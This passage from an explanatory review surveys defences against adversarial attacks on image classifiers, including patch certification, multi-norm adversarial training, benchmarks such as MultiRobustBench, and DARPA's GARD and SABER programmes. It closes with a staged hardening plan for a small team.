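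A camera may receive a picture that already contains a patch. With randomised smoothing, a certificate for the altered picture also covers the original. PatchCleanser can't certify the altered picture if the patch has fooled the classifier, because the mask that covers the patch will change the answer, and a certificate requires all the answers to agree. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but the user can't be sure that the label is safe.

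The defence MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks. When a 16-by-16-pixel patch had made the base classifier mislabel an ImageNet image, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate 35.1% of the time, while PatchCURE never did. A car could use such certificates to decide when to trust its reading of a sign, but it would need another way to handle the many readings that have no certificate.

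### Training on patches

Adversarial training can also use patches. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) trains a network on images in which the attack fills a rectangle instead of changing every pixel slightly. The trained network needs only one pass per image, so it is faster than masking, but its robustness is not certified and may not extend to patches of other sizes and shapes.

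The evidence on road signs is limited because the paper's stop-sign test used only 40 images, so each image counts for 2.5 percentage points. A team that tries this method should test it with patches larger and smaller than those used in training, and with several patches at once.

### Protecting the whole system

The published figures for masking and patch training come from digital images. Researchers have tested only two of the protections discussed here on real vehicles, sign memory and the University of Florida's corrections for stereo cameras, and both tests took place at controlled sites.

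Carmakers may not have intended sign memory as a defence, but they could adjust it to act as one, for example by requiring several sightings before the car stores a sign. The table shows the attacker's chance of success over 20 independent moments, assuming that at each moment hiding a sign has a 90% chance of working and a fake sign has a 10% chance.

| Sightings required | Real sign stays hidden | Car accepts fake sign |
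|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 39% | 61% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |

Requiring more sightings before a car accepts a sign makes fake signs less likely to succeed but real ones easier to hide. The right number depends on whether missing a stop sign or braking for a fake one would do more harm on a given road. It also depends on speed, because a faster car has less time to collect the sightings.

Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to take a majority vote over several frames. A vote would not have helped against their stickers, which fooled the classifier in more than four fifths of the frames. It might have helped if the car kept a single correct reading, but when an attack makes the classifier mistake one sign for another, the car collects conflicting readings. Wang and colleagues point out that the result then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which they did not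 test.

The camera's reading can also be checked against other information. A map of known signs could reveal that a stop sign is missing or has suddenly appeared, though it would be wrong about temporary signs and recent changes. Wang and colleagues confirmed camera-based sign recognition in 13 brands, and found no evidence that 12 of them used anything except the camera to recognise signs. The test signs stood on a car-park roof and were on no map, so the experiment doesn't show how much a map would help.

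Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could expose a false estimate from a stereo camera, but they can't read what is printed on a sign. RAND's study of military uses also listed the need to fool several kinds of sensor as a difficulty for attackers.

The University of Florida team corrected the stereo system itself. For conventional algorithms, they added software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these changes in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's test site. Because the changes deal with ambiguous matches directly, they should also help with ordinary fences, which cars encounter far more often than attacks.

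## One narrow target or a broad robustness programme

Most of the defences described so far protect against one kind of attack. Standard adversarial training handles small changes to every pixel, and masking handles a single printed patch. A defender can keep improving one such defence or try to protect against many kinds of attack at once.

"Broad" here can describe either a single model that resists many kinds of change or an organised programme in which several teams study many attacks and systems. The narrow alternative to both is one model, one perturbation budget and one score, such as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

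### From one norm to several

Robustness to one norm only partly carries over to others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) measured this on CIFAR-10 by training networks against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, ℓ1 changes totalling up to about 7.8, and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. The table shows each network's accuracy when the attacker could try two attacks on each image and needed only one to work.

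| Attacks used in training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation only | – | 0.0% |
| Both, averaging their losses | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, using whichever has the higher loss | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks scored 71.0% against those attacks alone, so a defender who looked only at that score would have missed its weakness to rotation. Training on both attacks helped a great deal, but the best networks still scored about five points lower than they would have if covering a second attack involved no trade-off.

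An attacker can also combine two attacks, for example by using part of the perturbation budget to rotate an image and the rest to make small pixel changes. This lowered the best network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Training time grows with each attack type the defence covers. With seven-step attacks, covering two types takes about 15 passes through the network per image, compared with 8 for one type. Averaging two networks that are each trained against one type isn't a reliable alternative, because the combination may resist neither attack.

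Tramèr and Boneh proved that some conflict is unavoidable in the invented task described earlier, which has one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. Shifting every input by 0.06 reverses the weak clues but not the strong one. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can turn the strong clue from +1 into −1, but would need a budget of about 10,000 × 0.03 = 300 to cancel the weak clues. A classifier that relies on either kind of clue therefore fails under one of the attacks. No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two, the same as always giving one answer. The conflict on CIFAR-10 was much milder, presumably because photographs contain more kinds of useful information.

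Training on several norms can also mask gradients. On MNIST, networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so small ℓ∞ changes to black pixels, which make up most of each image, had no effect. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but PGD doesn't find these changes because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Gradient-free attacks did find them, and accuracy fell to about 50%. A team that trains on several norms should therefore run a gradient-free attack for each norm.

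### Cheaper ways to cover several norms

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) combines three norms in one attack. At each step, the attack computes the gradient once and uses it to make one candidate image for each norm. It keeps the candidate with the highest loss and continues from there, so it can switch norms between steps, which three separate attacks can't do.

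The attack budgets on CIFAR-10 were 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The network correctly classified 47.0% of images under all three attacks, compared with 40.6% for simpler ways of combining the attacks. On MNIST, the figures were 58.4% and 42.1%.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes E-AT, a method that needs less compute. It starts from a network that already resists attacks in one norm and trains it only on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. There is a geometric reason to expect that resisting these two also gives some resistance to ℓ2 changes, so E-AT leaves out ℓ2 attacks when the ℓ2 budget is small enough according to its formula.

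E-AT uses only one of the two attacks on each batch, so it takes no more computation than ordinary adversarial training. It more often picks the attack that currently causes more errors. If the network misclassifies 60% of images under ℓ1 attacks and 40% under ℓ∞ attacks, 60% of the batches get the ℓ1 attack. On ImageNet, the fine-tuning can take as little as one pass through the training images.

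Progress since then has been slow. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks in a way that depends on the image. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified 18.23% of images under all three attacks, compared with 15.21% for the 2019 method from Maini and colleagues in the same comparison. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were 39.65% and 35.84%.

### Attacks nobody trained for

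A defender can't train on an attack that hasn't been invented yet. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) simulated this by keeping six attacks out of training. One was an ℓ1 attack and another warped the image like a rubber sheet. The others added fog, snow or a striped texture, or changed the values that JPEG compression stores. Each attack searched for the version of its distortion most likely to fool the network.

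Some of these attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues scored each network against specialists. A score of 100 means that it did as well, over six attack strengths, as the best networks trained on that same attack. These are some of their results on ImageNet-100:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score, six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
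| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training with small perturbations helped against unfamiliar attacks. But when Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose by 17 points while the average against unfamiliar attacks fell by about 5 points. A team that watched only the ℓ∞ score would have thought the model was still improving.

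ℓ2 training gave the best protection for its cost. Adding ℓ∞ attacks doubled the computation and raised the average by only 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend ℓ2 training as the starting point for resisting unfamiliar attacks. Their tests required the network to give a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder for the attacker than causing any error, so real protection is weaker than these scores suggest.

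### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of this kind. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The types included all three norms, colour changes, two kinds of warping, two attacks on JPEG data, and attacks limited by a measure of how different two pictures look to people.

For each attack, they divided the model's accuracy by that of a small network trained on exactly that attack, and multiplied by 100. The models did fairly well on average. The top three were:

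| Training | Clean accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| ℓ2 only, with a million generated images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 81.45% | 63.54 |

The ℓ2 model trained on less than 3% of the attacks in the test, yet it scored within about two points of the best model. So with enough data, a good narrow defence can do nearly as well on average as a broader one.

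Each model's lowest score across all the attacks was 3.30 or less, which means an accuracy of at most 3.3%. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. On the attack where a model scored lowest, the network trained on that one attack was at least 30 times as accurate.

This result needs some care, because the strongest attacks went far beyond the usual budgets. The ℓ∞ attacks, for example, went up to 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. A model can therefore have a very low worst-case score and still resist every attack its owner expects. But specialised networks did much better, so it was possible to resist these attacks. Talluri also found that worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below the average on leading CIFAR-10 models.

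Warping attacks were the hardest to resist. The best average score against the rubber-sheet attack was only 38.48. In further experiments, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised average scores but lowered the worst ones, mainly because of the rubber-sheet attack. Extra generated images raised the average and left the worst case about the same. Smaller networks often did better than larger ones, the opposite of the usual pattern with one norm. A team that needs broad protection can't assume that the methods behind the record ℓ∞ scores will provide it.

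### Blur, snow and other ordinary changes

Images can also be corrupted without an attacker. ImageNet-C, a test set that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, contains ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of common corruption, such as blur, noise, fog and snow, each at five strengths. Unlike adversarial changes, these corruptions are not optimised to fool a classifier.

Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their simulated snow and fog barely affected classifiers, while versions optimised to fool them caused confident mistakes. Light snow placed by an attacker did more damage than heavy random snow. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore useful evidence that a classifier can handle bad weather and poor cameras, but weak evidence that it can withstand attackers.

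AugMix, a training method by Hendrycks and others, blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. It doesn't train on attacks, so it needs much less compute than adversarial training. In tests by Kang and colleagues, it raised a ResNet-50's average score against the six unfamiliar attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. The score rose from 24.9 to 38.8 against warping, but only from 2.7 to 6.1 against ℓ∞ attacks. AugMix is a sensible first step for the factory camera described earlier, where dust and lighting matter more than attackers.

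The order of training may also matter. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started with an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how training it on one attack changed its resistance to others. Training on norm-limited attacks usually improved resistance to changes such as weather effects, but training on those changes tended to weaken resistance to norm-limited attacks. A team that fine-tunes a hardened model on blurred or foggy pictures should therefore rerun AutoAttack afterwards.

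Robustness carries over better to new kinds of image than to new attacks. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues trained models on several kinds of image and tested them on another (*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, 2022). Both robust accuracy and certified accuracy carried over, but visual similarity between the training and test images did not reliably predict how well. In a medical application, adversarial training improved robustness on unfamiliar images with little loss of clean accuracy.

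### GARD, a broad research programme

The best-known organised effort is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2019. In the launch announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA complained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. It wanted defences that could handle the many attacks possible in a given situation.

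DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), planned a 48-month programme in three phases. The first would use one sensor at a time, the second several sensors of the same type, and the third a mix of types, such as a camera with a microphone or a depth sensor. Every team working on defences had to cover still images and either audio or video. A separate team would build the testbed, and DARPA barred it from working on defences so that no team would design the tests for its own work.

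DARPA also set numerical goals. Let N be accuracy without an attack, P accuracy under attack without a defence, B accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M accuracy under attack with the new defence. The two main measures were

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

For images, the goals were 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the third.

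Results from CIFAR-10 show how ambitious these goals were. An ordinary network has about 95% accuracy without an attack and almost none under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Under those attacks, the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues, which DARPA named as an example of an existing defence, has 44.04% accuracy, and the current leader has 75.28%. The leader recovers 0.79 of the lost accuracy and improves on the older defence by a factor of 1.71, so after years of further research it meets only one of the two second-phase goals. The third-phase goal of a threefold improvement is impossible here because it would require 132% accuracy. That goal made sense only for problems where existing defences recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

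The programme was broad, but it excluded robustness to ordinary noise, methods that only detect attacks, and work on military data. It also relied on published attacks, and the teams were not supposed to invent new ones. The testbed team could adapt them to each test, but the record of broken defences suggests that testing a new defence often requires an attack designed for it.

Public information about GARD's cost is limited. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because it was ending. The total cost was probably several times the 2024 request, since the work lasted more than four years.

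GARD's clearest results are its public tools, which DARPA (2021) released while the programme was still running:

- Armory is a testbed that runs known attacks against a defence in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences. It began outside GARD, and the programme extended it.
- APRICOT is a dataset for testing how well printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes.
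- Google's self-study collection, the source of the exercises in AutoAdvExBench, contains deliberately weak defences for people to practise breaking.

DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, still recommends all four tools to researchers.

### Results from the testbed

Armory's baseline results show how hard it is to defend against patch attacks. In its *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, a version of PGD that changes only the pixels inside a patch achieved the attacker's goal on 99% of 100 test images, both with and without the baseline defence. A weaker attack succeeded on 56% without the defence and 61% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few images.

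Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* used scenes from a driving simulator. The table shows results on 20 street-level test scenes. The scores measure how well a detector finds and names objects, and a perfect score is 1.

| Sensors | Attack | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, baseline defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
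| Camera | Adversarial patch | 0.79 | 0.38 | Not tested |
| Camera and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Camera and depth | Adversarial patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With the camera alone, the baseline defence was JPEG compression, which made the results worse. With a depth sensor added, the baseline defence helped, although the attacker could alter the depth readings too. In scenes viewed from above, which were more difficult, a patch reduced the score from 0.60 to 0.04 with the camera alone and from 0.58 to 0.19 with both sensors.

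These baselines were starting points for GARD's teams to improve on, so they don't show what the programme's best defences could do. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said in a talk near the end of the programme that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against patches and noise patterns, and that some tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop's report of the talk gives no test scores, so readers can't tell from it whether GARD met its goals.

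### SABER and tests on real systems

DARPA's next programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole systems. According to DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, attacks on AI had not been demonstrated in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems remained largely unknown. The programme aims to build a red team, which plays the attacker, to test self-driving ground vehicles and drones.

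Nathaniel Bastian, who runs SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". An attacker might also target the sensors, the links that carry data between them, or the surroundings. SABER's plan allows four months for preparation and nine months for exercises with ground vehicles, then similar exercises with drones and a final stage to write up the lessons.

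DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) described SABER as a 24-month programme, with proposals due in May 2025. Even if work had started immediately, it would run until mid-2027, so the final results are not yet available. If DARPA publishes them, they could provide the evidence that laboratory tests lack.

### The case for each approach

The main argument for a narrow target is that it is easy to tell whether a defence has worked. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares image classifiers with chatbots. When there is a fixed limit on how much an attacker can change an image, an attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and a program can search for the worst case by following gradients. For a chatbot, a harmful answer has no formal definition, attackers can write anything,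 and people were still finding better attacks than automated methods. Researchers therefore struggle to measure whether chatbots are becoming safer.

Scores for a fixed budget are also easy to compare, and work on a narrow problem can produce lasting tools. Before the RobustBench leaderboard, researchers commonly tested new attacks on the same few public networks, two each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues warned that some attacks might have become too closely fitted to those networks. RobustBench, which they created, offered more than 80 robust models for download.

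Rando and colleagues also give the best reasons for not stopping at a narrow score. Even robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. They consider it necessary but not sufficient for security, because attackers can change images in other ways. Kang and colleagues found that continuing to train for one score can weaken a model against other kinds of attack.

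Rando and colleagues still favour well-defined problems for scientific research, arguing that if researchers can't solve those, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. They also describe the opposing view that researchers have finally moved on from artificial problems to real ones. Each view is reasonable for a different purpose. A scientist can choose a narrow problem because it is measurable, but a company has to choose one that resembles the attacks it expects. Real attackers mostly use simple tricks such as cropping and blurring.

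Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches directly, by giving a narrow team and a broad one the same time and money and then testing both with attacks that neither had seen. The evidence from separate projects suggests the following:

| | One model, one budget | One model, several attacks | Organised programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a measured gain | Minutes to hours on small images | Similar with E-AT, longer with a separate attack for each type | A year to the first main review of GARD |
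| Cost | One GPU for small images | One or a few GPUs for small images | $10 million requested for GARD's last budgeted year |
| New attacks | Some protection, which can fall as the training budget grows | Better on average, still very poor in the worst case | A stated aim, with no final scores in DARPA's summaries |
| Lasting tools | RobustBench and its models | MultiRobustBench | Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, APRICOT and practice defences |

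The narrow approach is clearly better for improving one model quickly. A broad programme makes more sense for an organisation with many systems, because teams can share the same testbed and attack library. A small team can get some of these benefits by using GARD's tools, which are now free.

### A staged plan for a small team

A small team can test broadly from the start but harden the model against one attack at a time:

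1. List the changes that attackers are likely to make, using the threat model. Choose four or five for development, and keep two others secret from whoever trains the model.
2. Measure the existing model on 1,000 images under each change, and record how many images survive all of them. This shows where the model is weakest before anyone spends time on training.
3. Make the cheap improvements first. Limit repeated queries, hide the model's scores, and train on ordinary changes with a method such as AugMix. Then measure again.
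4. Choose one budget and one score. If the threat model doesn't point to a particular norm, a moderate ℓ2 budget is a good default. Decide in advance how much clean accuracy the team will give up, then fine-tune a robust public model.
5. Repeat every test, including the secret ones. If only the chosen score has improved, try a smaller training budget before a larger one.
6. Add another attack to the training only if it is likely and the model still fails under it. E-AT is a cheap way to do this for ℓ∞ and ℓ1.
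7. Ask someone who did not build the defence to attack the whole system. Save each successful attack as a test for future versions.

For example, the company with the upload filter might get these invented results after the fifth step:

| Test | Accuracy before hardening | Accuracy after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 96% | 92% |
| Small perturbations, the chosen target | 0% | 55% |
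| Blurred pictures | 74% | 80% |
| Cropped pictures | 88% | 82% |
| Warped pictures, kept secret | 35% | 41% |

The narrow target has clearly worked, and some of the gain has carried over to blurring and warping. But the model has become worse at recognising cropped pictures, which the filter's users are far more likely to send than pictures altered with gradients. The company should add cropped pictures to the training data and test again before training the model against another norm. If accuracy on cropped pictures doesn't recover, the company should keep the old model and rely on query limits, because the hardened model would let more banned pictures through.
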